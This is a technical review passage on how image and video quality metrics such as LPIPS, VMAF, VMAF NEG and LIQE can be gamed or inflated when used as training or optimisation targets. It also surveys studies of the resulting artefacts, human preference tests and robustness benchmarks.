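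This happened even with metrics that agreed well with ordinary ratings. The table compares each metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings in LIVE, a collection of conventionally damaged photographs, with its agreement with people's votes on the networks' results. Choosing at random would give an agreement of 0.5.

| Metric | Correlation in LIVE | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
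|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSIM | 0.965 | 0.522 | 0.490 | 0.525 | 0.563 |
| VIF | 0.957 | 0.589 | 0.607 | 0.655 | 0.540 |
| VSI | 0.956 | 0.518 | 0.470 | 0.487 | 0.576 |
| DISTS | 0.954 | 0.602 | 0.790 | 0.704 | 0.833 |
| MAD | 0.951 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.681 | 0.651 |
| GMSD | 0.948 | 0.417 | 0.454 | 0.469 | 0.567 |
| LPIPS | 0.932 | 0.657 | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.834 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.932 | 0.623 | 0.568 | 0.655 | 0.665 |
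| NLPD | 0.914 | 0.622 | 0.514 | 0.629 | 0.652 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.747 | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.584 | 0.496 |

FSIM has the highest correlation on LIVE but is close to chance on the optimised images, while LPIPS has one of the lower correlations on LIVE but does best overall on the optimised images. GMSD is worse than chance in three tasks. The test design explains part of this, since each metric nearly always gives the higher score to the network trained on it. But only 10 of the 55 pairings include the network trained on GMSD, so GMSD must also have misranked many images optimised for other metrics.

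### The artefacts and their causes

Ding and colleagues linked the visible defects to the design of the metrics. Blur was common in all four tasks and came mainly from networks trained with absolute error, NLPD or MS-SSIM. These networks produced something like an average of the possible originals.

FSIM, VSI and GMSD produced ringing, a series of light and dark ripples beside edges. All three depend heavily on gradient magnitude, the size of the brightness change from one pixel to the next regardless of its direction. For example, a smooth slope in the reference with pixel values 100, 120, 140 and 160 has the same three steps of 20 as a ripple with values 100, 120, 100 and 120, so a metric that compared only step sizes would score the ripple as a perfect copy of the slope. FSIM and VSI also use other features, but these evidently carry too little weight to prevent ringing.

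Networks trained with MAD ("most apparent distortion") produced white dots on otherwise sharp structures. For clearly visible damage, MAD compares simple statistics of how striped filters at several scales and orientations respond to each image. Many unnatural images share those statistics with a photograph, and the networks learned to produce some that differ from it by scattered dots.

Training with VIF exaggerated contrast. The metric normalises using only the reference image's statistics, so stronger contrast counts as extra information, and no term penalises it. In one compressed picture of an aeroplane, the VIF network increased the overall contrast too much and faded the colours.

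Optimising for GMSD, which discards local brightness, produced a rather dark denoised image. Optimising for NLPD turned a compressed image of an aeroplane reddish. NLPD was designed for greyscale images, and applying it separately to red, green and blue ignores hue and saturation. Optimising for CW-SSIM, a version of SSIM that tolerates small shifts, covered the same aeroplane image with a repeating pattern.

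Only some of these defects come from gaming the metric. A blurry result is the best solution under absolute error, and VIF explicitly rewards contrast. The ripples and dots, however, score well because the metrics detect them poorly. Such patterns are rare in the collections of damaged photographs that researchers use to test metrics, which helps explain how metrics with these weaknesses could correlate so well with ratings. Ding and colleagues caution that a different network or starting point could produce different artefacts.

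The recovery test partly predicted these results. MS-SSIM, NLPD and DISTS recovered the reference and did not cause ringing or white dots in training. But the test did not predict which metric would give the best pictures. NLPD produced blurry pictures, while LPIPS produced some of the best even though it had trouble recovering the reference in the earlier DISTS experiments.

### Why no metric won every task

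In denoising, the input contains the whole picture mixed with noise, and the network has to separate the two. Smoothing is often the right choice, which suits MS-SSIM and absolute error. Networks trained with these metrics cleaned flat areas well but also smoothed away some texture. Networks trained with LPIPS or DISTS kept the texture but sometimes left noise in flat areas, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the metrics treating noise as plausible texture.

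In the other three tasks, the input has lost information that the network must fill in. There, a metric that favours smoothness leads to blur, and one that represents fine texture has the advantage. DISTS was significantly better than LPIPS in super-resolution, where tolerance for rearranged details in textures such as grass or fabric matters most. The same tolerance is a weakness in denoising, because the true details are still partly visible and the network does not need to replace them.

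### Hacking LPIPS and DISTS

LPIPS and DISTS do better than other metrics, but that does not make them safe to optimise. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained small networks of about 33,000 parameters each to alter photographs before JPEG compression. Each network was trained only to improve one metric's score for the compressed result against the original photograph. A developer could add such a network to a compression program to improve its benchmark results.

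The networks improved scores by up to 36.8% on LPIPS, 34.5% on DISTS, 98.0% on VIF and 22.6% on HaarPSI, which compares local detail at several scales. The team then showed 531 people pairs of compressed images, one with the alteration and one without.

| Metric | Altered version chosen by the metric (%) | Altered version chosen by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0 | 32.2 |
| VIF | 76.3 | 1.3 |
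| DISTS | 73.8 | 22.4 |
| HaarPSI | 57.5 | 17.9 |

People usually preferred the untouched version for every metric, and nearly always for VIF. The compression was very heavy, so these figures may not hold at the quality settings photographers normally use. With a standard JPEG program, the average gain was 18.9% for LPIPS and 6.3% for DISTS, so DISTS was harder to inflate but still vulnerable. DISTS also did not penalise the images optimised for LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar structures. PSNR and SSIM did detect the damage.

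### Why VMAF rewards contrast

The most consequential case is VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion), which Netflix developed to predict how viewers would rate compressed films and television programmes. It compares each frame with the original and combines VIF at four scales with measures of motion and lost detail to give a score that is normally capped at 100. Netflix made VMAF freely available, and developers of video codecs (programs that compress and decompress video) now use it widely to compare their products.

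Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues found in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) that simple edits before compression could raise a video's VMAF score. They tried sharpening (unsharp masking) and histogram equalisation, which increases contrast by spreading an image's brightness values over the available range. Equalisation raised the VMAF score of one time-lapse clip from 68 to 74, while its SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. The effect varied between clips, and sharpening did not improve the score of one showing a running crowd. The team did not ask viewers to judge the results, and some of the edited frames looked almost the same as the originals.

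Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explained the cause on behalf of Netflix. VIF treats each small region of the test image as the reference region multiplied by a gain g, plus some noise. If S is the strength of the detail in the reference, $\sigma_v^2$ the noise that the processing added and $\sigma_N^2$ a fixed amount of noise in human vision, then

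$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\sum\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{g^2S}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_N^2}\right)}{\sum\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{S}{\sigma_N^2}\right)}$$

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the distorted image and divides it by the same estimate for the reference, with both summed over all regions. An exact copy has a gain of 1 relative to the reference, no added noise and a VIF of 1. Compression usually lowers the gain, while multiplying every pixel by 1.5 raises it to 1.5 without adding noise. If the variance of the reference signal is 50 times that of the visual noise in every region, this multiplication raises VIF to 1.20.

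The detail-loss measure has a similar loophole. It splits the detail at each point into a restored part, which matches the reference, and an added part, which does not. The restored part normally cannot exceed the detail in the reference, but the measure makes an exception for contrast enhancement. If the ratio of horizontal to vertical detail is nearly the same as in the reference, all of the detail counts as restored. Suppose the reference has values of 10 and 5 at some point and the test image has 15 and 7.5. The ratio is unchanged, so the full 15 and 7.5 count as restored.

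These features have a purpose, since viewers often like a moderate increase in contrast. But Li acknowledged that VMAF overestimates quality when developers increase contrast too much.

### How viewers judged the inflated videos

Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, tuned several kinds of edit to raise VMAF on 618 high-definition videos. CLAHE, a local form of histogram equalisation, was the most effective, with a median gain of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. An unedited video compared with itself already scores close to 100, so these gains appear only when the usual upper limit on the score is turned off. When VMAF rose by more than 50, picture quality usually fell.

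The team also had 114 people compare versions of six videos. In pairs of an original and an edited version, people chose the original 58.3% of the time, although the edits had raised VMAF by 46% on average. The edits that viewers ranked highest and lowest raised VMAF by almost the same amount. Drago's tone mapping, which compresses the range of brightness in a scene, raised it by an average of 37 and ranked highest, above the original. A combination of sharpening and gamma correction, which mainly lightens or darkens the middle tones, raised it by 35 and ranked lowest.

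Developers have an incentive to exploit this. Siniukov and colleagues cite work on libaom, an encoder for the AV1 video format, in which preprocessing reduced the amount of data needed for a given VMAF score by 37.9%, while optimising only the compression saved 4.7%. A company that compared encoders by VMAF could therefore mistake added contrast for a large advance in compression.

### VMAF NEG

Netflix released VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain", to separate compression from enhancement. It limits VIF's gain to 1 and prevents the restored detail from exceeding the detail in the reference. Li compared the two versions on the first frame of a standard test clip, without the usual upper limit on scores. The sharpening used the same settings as the unsharp masking example in the previous section.

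| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with libaom, tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

VMAF scores the tuned encoding higher than the ordinary one, but its No Enhancement Gain (NEG) version reverses the order. On two collections of rated videos with compression or scaling damage, switching to NEG had no noticeable effect on correlation with viewers' ratings. However, NEG also lowers the scores of edits that viewers would like. Like most full-reference metrics, it treats the reference as perfect.

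NEG scores can still be inflated. In tests on compressed video, Siniukov and colleagues used sharpening and gamma correction to raise them by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%. One likely reason is that NEG's limits apply only when contrast exceeds the reference's. If compression would reduce the gain to 0.8, sharpening the video first can bring it back towards 1 and raise the score. The team's viewers judged videos tuned for VMAF but not those tuned for NEG, so some of the increase may reflect better quality.

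Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) found a bigger problem when they trained directly on NEG. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, they used a differentiable version of the metric to fine-tune three image codecs based on neural networks. NEG was a reasonable choice because earlier research had found that it agreed best with human judgments of images from JPEG AI, a compression standard based on neural networks. In each codec, they fine-tuned either the encoder, which compresses the image, or the decoder, which reconstructs it, and left the other unchanged. The table gives NEG scores for the brightness channel.

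| Codec | Part fine-tuned | PSNR before and after (dB) | VMAF NEG before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | Encoder | 31.55 → 29.22 | 79.8 → 82.8 |
| Cheng2020 | Decoder | 31.55 → 13.86 | 79.8 → 85.1 |
| Mbt2018 | Encoder | 31.68 → 29.94 | 78.8 → 82.5 |
| Mbt2018 | Decoder | 31.68 → 20.91 | 78.8 → 82.0 |
| TCM | Encoder | 35.20 → 31.91 | 87.2 → 89.4 |
| TCM | Decoder | 35.20 → 13.61 | 87.2 → 89.9 |

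A PSNR of 31.55 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 7 grey levels, and 13.86 to about 52. The pictures were also visibly worse, which PSNR alone would not prove. The Cheng2020 decoder covered its images with horizontal lines and ringing, and the other two added fine checkerboard patterns. A high score did not require this damage. With Mbt2018, fine-tuning the encoder instead of the decoder gave a slightly higher NEG score and lowered PSNR by less than 2 decibels.

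Training the encoder probably did less harm because its output still passed through a decoder trained to reproduce photographs, whereas a decoder under training can add any pattern directly to the image. Consistent with this, the last few layers were the most sensitive. Fine-tuning only the final block of Cheng2020, with about 10,000 parameters, lowered PSNR to 23.5.

VMAF's design may explain why added lines and checkerboards lower its score so little. Li notes that the original detail measure was paired with another that penalised added impairments, but VMAF uses only the one for lost detail. VIF, which is also part of VMAF, should still register the added patterns as noise, but evidently not strongly enough to lower the score much.

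Keeping some pixel error in the loss prevented the collapse. When Fingscheidt and colleagues gave 80% of the image-quality weight to NEG and 10% each to squared error and MS-SSIM, the Cheng2020 decoder kept a PSNR of 31.1, and its NEG score still rose to 81.8. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) supports the same precaution for standard VMAF, reporting that direct optimisation of an image reached a score of 100 even though the result was of noticeably poor quality.

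VMAF can be useful for testing despite these problems. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Don't Mislead* reports correlations of about 0.9 between viewers' ratings and both VMAF and NEG in a test of neural codecs. But a metric that ranks existing codecs well can still be a bad sole target for training a new one.

Netflix released a new generation of the metric in June 2026. In *VMAF v1*, Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the old version was not sensitive enough to distracting artefacts such as visible blocks, so they included the missing measure of added impairments. According to the software company Fora Soft, v1 also limits enhancement gain by default. Both changes address weaknesses that developers had exploited, but the codec experiments by Fingscheidt and colleagues predate v1, so it is an open question whether v1 resists direct training. Developers are still tuning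 for the score. StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* reports that another AV1 encoder gained a VMAF mode in 2026 that sharpens the video before compressing it.

### LPIPS and invented detail

A full-reference metric can also mislead when nobody has optimised against it. Yu and colleagues found that LPIPS gives better scores to restorations from GANs than to those from newer diffusion models, even where the diffusion results look better. The diffusion results in their examples include buildings with clearer outlines, faces with more believable anatomy and animals with more realistic fur. They regard this as a basic limitation of LPIPS, which measures differences between features but does not measure whether new texture makes sense.

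LPIPS measures how close an image is to the original, not how attractive it is. If a diffusion model replaces lost fur with beautiful new fur whose strands lie in different places, the output differs from the original, and a similarity metric should penalise that difference.

A user study by Yu and colleagues shows that viewers do not always like invented detail. It compared SUPIR, a diffusion model that some of the team had helped to develop, with HAT, which is not a diffusion model. Overall, people rated SUPIR at least as good as HAT in 83.5% of cases. But they rated HAT at least as good as SUPIR in 77.7% of cases for hand-drawn images and 66.6% for cartoons and comics. The team suggests that SUPIR may distort stylised content. Penalising departures from the input would have been appropriate for many of those drawings.

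This defence does not fully explain the ranking, because GANs invent detail too. Many GAN restorers train partly on distances between the feature maps of VGG, a recognition network, and Ding and colleagues describe the VGG version of LPIPS as a generalisation of that loss. Training on such a similar loss may therefore improve a GAN's LPIPS score without making its output more faithful. Checking this would require comparing GANs and diffusion models trained with and without such a loss.

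LPIPS also penalises harmless and harmful invented details by the same rule. Moving a blade of grass and changing a letter on a sign both alter the features at some position, and the penalty depends on how much the features change, not on whether a viewer would care. In 2020, Ding and colleagues found LPIPS somewhat oversensitive to replaced texture. In one of their examples, it rated a GAN's result below two non-GAN restorations that looked worse, while DISTS agreed well with human perception.

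The ranking is wrong if LPIPS is supposed to predict which restoration people will like, but it may be correct if the aim is to stay close to the original. To find out how often it is correct, researchers would have to ask viewers both which restoration in each pair looks better and which is closer to the reference. Yu and colleagues report only preferences. The penalty on invented detail is useful in training even when it is too strict, because without it a model could replace a face or a word with a more attractive one without being penalized.

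## Maximising a no-reference score on a single image

The simplest way to exploit a no-reference metric is to change the pixels of one photograph until its score goes up, without training a generator. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents* with LIQE, the CLIP-based metric that averages five quality grades. They then tried to keep the picture realistic, first by penalising changes to it and then by using a diffusion model to produce the changes.

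### Changing the pixels directly

If q(x) is the metric's score for image x, the aim is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\; q(x)$$

A program starts from a photograph $x_0$ and repeatedly moves its pixel values a small step along the metric's gradient. With LIQE, the score rose, but the picture developed pronounced texture and colour distortions and looked worse than at the start. Much the same team had already maximised BRISQUE, CORNIA, Ma19 and UNIQUE, which range from hand-designed statistics to deep networks, in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). All four gave higher scores to images with annoying distortions.

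The number of pixel values explains much of this. A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them, and the program can change each one separately. If changing each value by one grey level raised the score by a millionth of a point, changing all of them would raise it by almost 0.8 points, a large step on a five-grade scale. The changes don't have to form features such as edges, fur or leaves, and LIQE's training images contain almost no evidence about other patterns. The result stays close to the original photograph only because the program starts from it.

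### Adding a fidelity term

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, a standard way to restore a damaged image $x_0$, picks the image $x$ that is most likely to be the true one given $x_0$. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to $p(x_0|x)\,p(x)$. The factor $p(x_0|x)$ measures how well $x$ accounts for $x_0$. The prior, $p(x)$, is the probability of $x$ before observing $x_0$, so it should be high for natural photographs and low for noise.

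Zhang and colleagues used the metric as the prior, with $p(x)\propto e^{\lambda q(x)}$, and a distance D for the other factor, with $p(x_0|x)\propto e^{-D(x,x_0)}$. Maximising the product is then the same as solving

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\; D(x,x_0)-\lambda\,q(x)$$

A larger λ gives the metric more weight. Even with the best λ, the result scored higher on LIQE than the original photograph but looked no better. As λ increased, artefacts became more visible, until the picture resembled the one from direct maximisation.

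A simplified case shows why no value of λ helps. Suppose D is the square of the distance t that the image has moved, and the score rises by b for each unit of distance in the steepest direction. The program minimises t² − λbt, which is lowest at t = λb/2. So λ changes how far the image moves but not the direction, which depends only on the metric. If that direction is a meaningless pattern, changing λ only makes the pattern fainter or stronger.

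The distance in this experiment was also loose. The team reduced both images to 1/32 of their width and height before comparing them, which turns a 512-pixel photograph into a 16-by-16 thumbnail. Broad colours and shapes survive the reduction, but fine patterns average out, so the program could add them while barely increasing the distance. But a stricter distance would not have solved the problem. The 2022 paper used SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS and a limit on the largest pixel change, and with each of them the program still found image changes that viewers could not see but that changed the score by a large amount.

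The underlying fault is that the metric is a poor image prior. Training it to rank photographs teaches it which of two photographs people prefer, but not how to tell a photograph from any other arrangement of pixels.

### Searching through a diffusion model

A diffusion model has learned much more about what photographs look like. Zhang and colleagues kept the same objective but had the program adjust the noise from which a diffusion model generates the picture, instead of the pixels. If h(z) is the image that the model makes from noise z, the problem becomes

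$$z^*=\arg\min_z\; D(h(z),x_0)-\lambda\,q(h(z))$$

The search needs a starting z that reproduces the photograph. Running a diffusion model backwards usually gives only an approximate one, because undoing a step requires the network's noise estimate for an image that the program has not yet recovered. A method called EDICT avoids this by processing two copies of the image, u and v, and updating each with the estimate for the other:

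$$u_{t-1}=a_t u_t+b_t\,\epsilon(v_t)\qquad v_{t-1}=a_t v_t+b_t\,\epsilon(u_{t-1})$$

Here ε is the network's noise estimate, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants. To undo the step, the program computes $\epsilon(u_{t-1})$ from the copy it already has, solves the right-hand equation for $v_t$, and then solves the left-hand one for $u_t$. EDICT also blends the copies at each step to keep them similar, and the blending is reversible too.

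The team used Stable Diffusion 2.0 with ControlNet, an add-on network that gives the model the damaged photograph as a guide. Both networks stayed fixed. Each search ran for at most 40 rounds of 20 denoising steps each. This time the pictures improved. In one example, a search guided by LIQE removed blur around an animal's tail and produced natural-looking fur.

The best evidence that such improvements are real comes from MS-LIQE, the team's later version of LIQE. The team applied the method to the outputs of existing enhancement programs and asked people to compare each picture before and after. People preferred the new version in 76.8% of trials for low-light photographs, 79.6% and 85.6% for two collections of super-resolution results, and 88.0% for restored faces. Each figure is based on only ten pairs, which the team chose partly because the two versions differed a lot, so the typical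 gain may be smaller. People were also asked only which picture looked better, so the results don't show which was closer to the scene.

### Why the diffusion model helps

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which for this picture size has 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. A change to the noise passes through the denoising steps and then through the decoder that turns the compressed version into pixels. These networks learned from real pictures, so the change tends to come out as different fur or a sharper edge rather than scattered pixel errors.

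Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, measured a related effect in Stable Diffusion XL. They added disturbances of equal strength to the starting noise in eight frequency bands, and found that the effect on the output fell steadily as frequency rose. In their simplified model, the denoiser acts as a filter that keeps a share of each pattern equal to

$$\frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR}+1}$$

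SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio at that frequency. Noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but the signal in images weakens as frequency rises. If the signal's power falls with the square of the frequency, an SNR of 4 at one frequency drops to 1 at twice that frequency and 0.25 at four times. The filter then keeps 80%, 50% and 20% of the pattern at these three frequencies. A search through the noise therefore has little influence over the finest patterns, which are the easiest to add when the program controls the pixels.

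The diffusion model makes bad images harder to reach but does not exclude them. Because EDICT is exactly reversible, every compressed image corresponds to some noise, including those that decode to distorted pictures. Experiments that removed parts of the method confirm that the search needs other constraints. Without ControlNet, the results contained invented, over-smoothed and cartoon-like content. Without the fidelity term, details improved but the colours drifted from those of the photograph.

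The thumbnail comparison that failed in pixel space is useful here because it preserves the colours and layout while the diffusion model fills in plausible detail. But it cannot ensure that the detail is accurate. Changing a letter a few pixels wide barely alters a 16-by-16 thumbnail, so ControlNet has to do most to protect text and other small features.

In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) optimised only the noise given to a text-to-image model, with nothing tying the result to a particular image. When they used average brightness as the reward for the prompt "black duck", the duck was white after 50 steps. They attribute such failures to noise unlike any used in the model's training. A vector of 16,384 random values with variance 1 almost always has a length close to 128. The all-zero vector has the highest probability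 density, but random sampling practically never produces anything near it, so the model's behaviour there is unreliable. Penalising atypical noise kept the pictures closer to their prompts.

However, *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that limiting the noise is not enough, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different picture. When the reward was darkness, a search with such limits still produced almost completely black images, without the white cat described in the prompt. Penalising changes to the model's output images worked better, which supports Zhang and colleagues' use of a fidelity term that compares images.

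### Eight metrics as optimisation targets

Because the method produced usable pictures, Zhang and colleagues could compare metrics by the pictures that resulted from each. They took 500 photographs with real, mixed defects from three collections of rated images and enhanced each photograph once under each of eight metrics, keeping everything else the same, including λ.

The eight metrics form 28 pairs. For each pair, the team selected 20 photographs on which the two results differed strongly, while keeping the subjects varied. Each of 25 participants therefore made 560 comparisons, choosing the better-looking result each time, plus 20 repeated ones to check consistency. The team converted the 14,000 choices into a score μ for each metric, using the model

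$$P(i\text{ preferred to }j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt2\times1.0484}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A lead of 1 means that people prefer that metric's result 75% of the time. The table compares these scores with the metrics' Spearman correlations with human ratings on SPAQ, a collection that none of them had trained on.

| Metric | Correlation with ratings | Rank by correlation | Score as a target | Rank as a target |
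|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIQE | 0.881 | 1 | 1.220 | 1 |
| MUSIQ | 0.853 | 3 | 1.088 | 2 |
| UNIQUE | 0.838 | 4 | 0.870 | 3 |
| HyperIQA | 0.776 | 7 | 0.433 | 4 |
| DBCNN | 0.789 | 6 | 0.294 | 5 |
| CLIP-IQA+ | 0.855 | 2 | −0.812 | 6 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.827 | 5 | −0.886 | 7 |
| NIQE | 0.706 | 8 | −2.218 | 8 |

CLIP-IQA+ had the second-highest correlation with human ratings but ranked sixth as an optimisation target. By the formula, people would prefer LIQE's result to CLIP-IQA+'s about 91% of the time, although the two metrics' correlations with human ratings differ by less than 0.03. PaQ-2-PiQ did even worse as a target, even though it agreed best with people's choices between finished super-resolution results in the test of 20 metrics described earlier.

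Correlation still carries some information. The same metrics are at the top and bottom of both rankings. The Spearman correlation between the rankings is 0.62, which is too low to be statistically reliable with only eight metrics. It rises to 0.86 without CLIP-IQA+, so that one metric causes much of the mismatch.

The differences between metrics suggest what makes a good target. LIQE and UNIQUE were trained to rank pairs of images from six rating collections, whereas most of the others were trained on one. MUSIQ, HyperIQA and DBCNN were all trained on KonIQ and have between 15 and 27 million parameters, but MUSIQ did significantly better than the other two, perhaps because it processes the image at several sizes. MS-LIQE combines LIQE's CLIP network and training on several collections with MUSIQ's use of several image sizes. People preferred its results to those of LIQE, MUSIQ and UNIQUE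 in 76.4%, 78.6% and 82.5% of trials, respectively. These results support the explanations above, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each change.

### Is shortcut learning the explanation?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two rankings differ because of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer in its training data. Fine detail, for example, often accompanies high ratings. A metric that relied on this cue would correlate well with human ratings on similar photographs, but an optimiser could raise its score by adding unwanted detail.

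Some of the pictures are consistent with the tendency of several no-reference metrics to reward sharpening. Maximising MUSIQ unnaturally enlarged the fine hairs along the edge of the animal's tail, and maximising UNIQUE sometimes deblurred the image too much.

The shortcut explanation fits CLIP-IQA+ less well, because optimising for this metric left the pictures almost unchanged, and exploiting a shortcut should usually leave visible traces. The team suggests instead that CLIP-IQA+ may represent quality poorly because it learns new phrases but leaves CLIP's weights fixed. LIQE also uses CLIP, but retrains it.

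The experiment's settings may have contributed too. The team rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 by passing its scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, but metrics with the same range can still have gradients of different strengths. The slope of such a curve is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the rescaled score, so at 0.95 it is only about a fifth as steep as at 0.5. Every metric used the same λ and at most 40 rounds, so a metric with weak gradients would change the image very little.

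Repeating the search for CLIP-IQA+ with a larger λ and more rounds would help distinguish these explanations. If the score climbed steeply while the picture stayed the same or got worse, that would suggest the search had found a shortcut. If the picture improved, the original settings were too weak for this metric.

The low rank also does not show that CLIP-IQA+ is dangerous to optimise. Leaving a good photograph alone is the right decision, and in one example this gave a better result than optimising NIQE, which caused visible distortions. But most of the photographs had defects, and a metric that leads the search to change almost nothing will usually rank below one that leads it to repair them. Zhang and colleagues say the ranking applies only to this combination of diffusion model, fidelity measure and search procedure.

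### Invisible changes that raise scores

Researchers test a metric's robustness by looking for the worst case, a change that viewers can hardly see but that alters the score substantially. The 2022 paper started from 12 images and produced 192 altered versions that its 15 viewers generally could not tell from the originals. Hardly any pixel value changed by more than 4 levels out of 255. On the original images, all four metrics correlated with human ratings at 0.90 or higher. Adding the versions altered to fool a given metric lowered that metric's correlation to between −0.18 and 0.24.

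Images that received misleading scores from one metric mostly did not receive them from the others, whose correlations stayed between 0.61 and 0.98. This suggests that each metric has its own weaknesses, so checking one metric with another may help. However, *SEGA* (2025) reports score changes that do transfer between no-reference metrics.

Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, tested 15 metrics against nine kinds of score-raising change. All 15 were susceptible, but to very different degrees. With each metric's normal scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the average rise was 0.10 for MANIQA, 0.17 for NIMA and 0.18 for RankIQA, but 0.52 for PaQ-2-PiQ and 2.59 for FPR, which estimates the features of the missing reference image. MetaIQA and the video metric MDTVSFA were also robust by other measures.

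MANIQA was the most resistant metric overall, particularly to patterns that are the same for every image, while CLIP-IQA was the most resistant in most tests that tailored the change to each image. Many of the resistant metrics crop or resize the image before scoring it, which may disrupt fine patterns. The benchmark estimated visible damage with SSIM and pixel error, not with human viewers, so people might have noticed some of the changes.

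High agreement with human ratings does not guarantee robustness. In *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024) chose the Linearity metric for their experiments because it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with human scores but only medium robustness. They studied ways to clean an image before scoring it, which is harder for quality metrics than for object recognition because cleaning can also blur the image or remove real defects that the metric should count.

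Newer methods have made metrics more robust, but none is a general solution. In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) trained a full-reference metric on altered images, using unaltered images with known ratings as fixed points for the ranking. Under types of alteration not used in training, rank correlation on KADID-10k rose from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84. Other methods, including *FS-IQA* (2025), aim for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee on how far a limited change to an image can move its score. According to *BiRQA*, such defences are still too slow for real-time use.

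### Do worst cases predict what training will find?

Maximising the score on a single image can show that, in the worst case, an image scores high without looking better than the original. It does not show that a generator will learn to make such images. A program that edits one photograph can fit its changes to those particular pixels, while a generator has to raise the score across many images with one set of parameters. A generator trained with reinforcement learning also does not receive the metric's gradient.

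Training is also less restricted because a generator may make visible changes. A metric that resists faint patterns can still reward strong ones. Antsiferova and colleagues found that every metric they tested became less robust as they allowed more damage to the image.

Existing comparisons suggest that robustness tests poorly predict how a metric will behave as a target. UNIQUE was the least stable of the four metrics in the 2022 paper, yet it came third of eight when the search went through a diffusion model. In *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024) found that video super-resolution models trained with MANIQA or NIMA produced artificial patterns, though these were two of the most resistant metrics in the benchmark. They found no such patterns with CLIP-IQA or with PaQ-2-PiQ, whose score had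 risen five times as much as MANIQA's in the benchmark. PaQ-2-PiQ's small weight in the loss may explain the lack of patterns, so this result does not show that the metric is safe.

The tests may predict the kind of damage better than they predict which metrics will cause it. Kashkarov and colleagues say the faint noise and artificial patterns in their trained models' output resemble those in the robustness benchmark, even though nobody had trained the models to fool a metric.

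## Restoration models trained on no-reference quality rewards

Training experiments larger than those of Kashkarov and colleagues have also had mixed results. Some models trained on quality scores produce images that people clearly prefer, while others add artefacts or replace what was in the scene. The good results mostly come from training that also compares the output with an original photograph.

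### Choosing training targets with MUSIQ

*Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* provides the most direct human evidence in favour of these metrics. Its experiments use HGGT, a dataset of 20,193 groups, each containing an original image patch and four enhanced versions. The previous best method trained a super-resolution network to reproduce enhanced versions picked at random from those that people had marked as better than the original.

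The study replaced the human labels with MUSIQ. At each training step, a program cuts the same small patch from every candidate image, scores the patches and uses the highest-scoring one as the target. The network only learns to imitate existing images and never receives MUSIQ's gradient, which limits the harm a flaw in MUSIQ can do. In rare cases, MUSIQ gives the top score to a version that people marked as worse than the original.

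In a second stage, MUSIQ also became part of the loss:

$$\tilde L = L(\hat y, y) - 0.05\,Q(\hat y)$$

Here ŷ is the network's output, y is the target and Q is the MUSIQ score. L combines absolute pixel error with a distance between feature maps. Even with this reference term, ordinary fine-tuning produced stripes in skies and alternating red and blue pixels on dark rock.

The team removed most of this noise with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction:

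$$W' = W + BA$$

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. At a rank of 24, LoRA trains 48,000 numbers for a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix instead of a million. This gives the network less freedom to produce the precise patterns that raise MUSIQ's score. The table shows results for SwinIR, one of the two networks in the study.

| Training | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | Q-Align |
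|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets that people marked as better | 22.30 | 0.169 | 66.39 | 3.56 |
| Targets chosen by MUSIQ | 22.08 | 0.167 | 68.08 | 3.67 |
| Targets chosen by MUSIQ, and MUSIQ in the loss | 21.77 | 0.174 | 70.81 | 3.75 |
| Highest-scoring image in each test group | – | – | 69.64 | 3.78 |

Q-Align was a held-out metric, and its scores also rose, which suggests that the gains do not come only from exploiting MUSIQ. But the final network's MUSIQ score is higher than the average for the best images in the test groups, while its Q-Align score is slightly lower. Part of the last gain in MUSIQ may therefore be specific to that metric.

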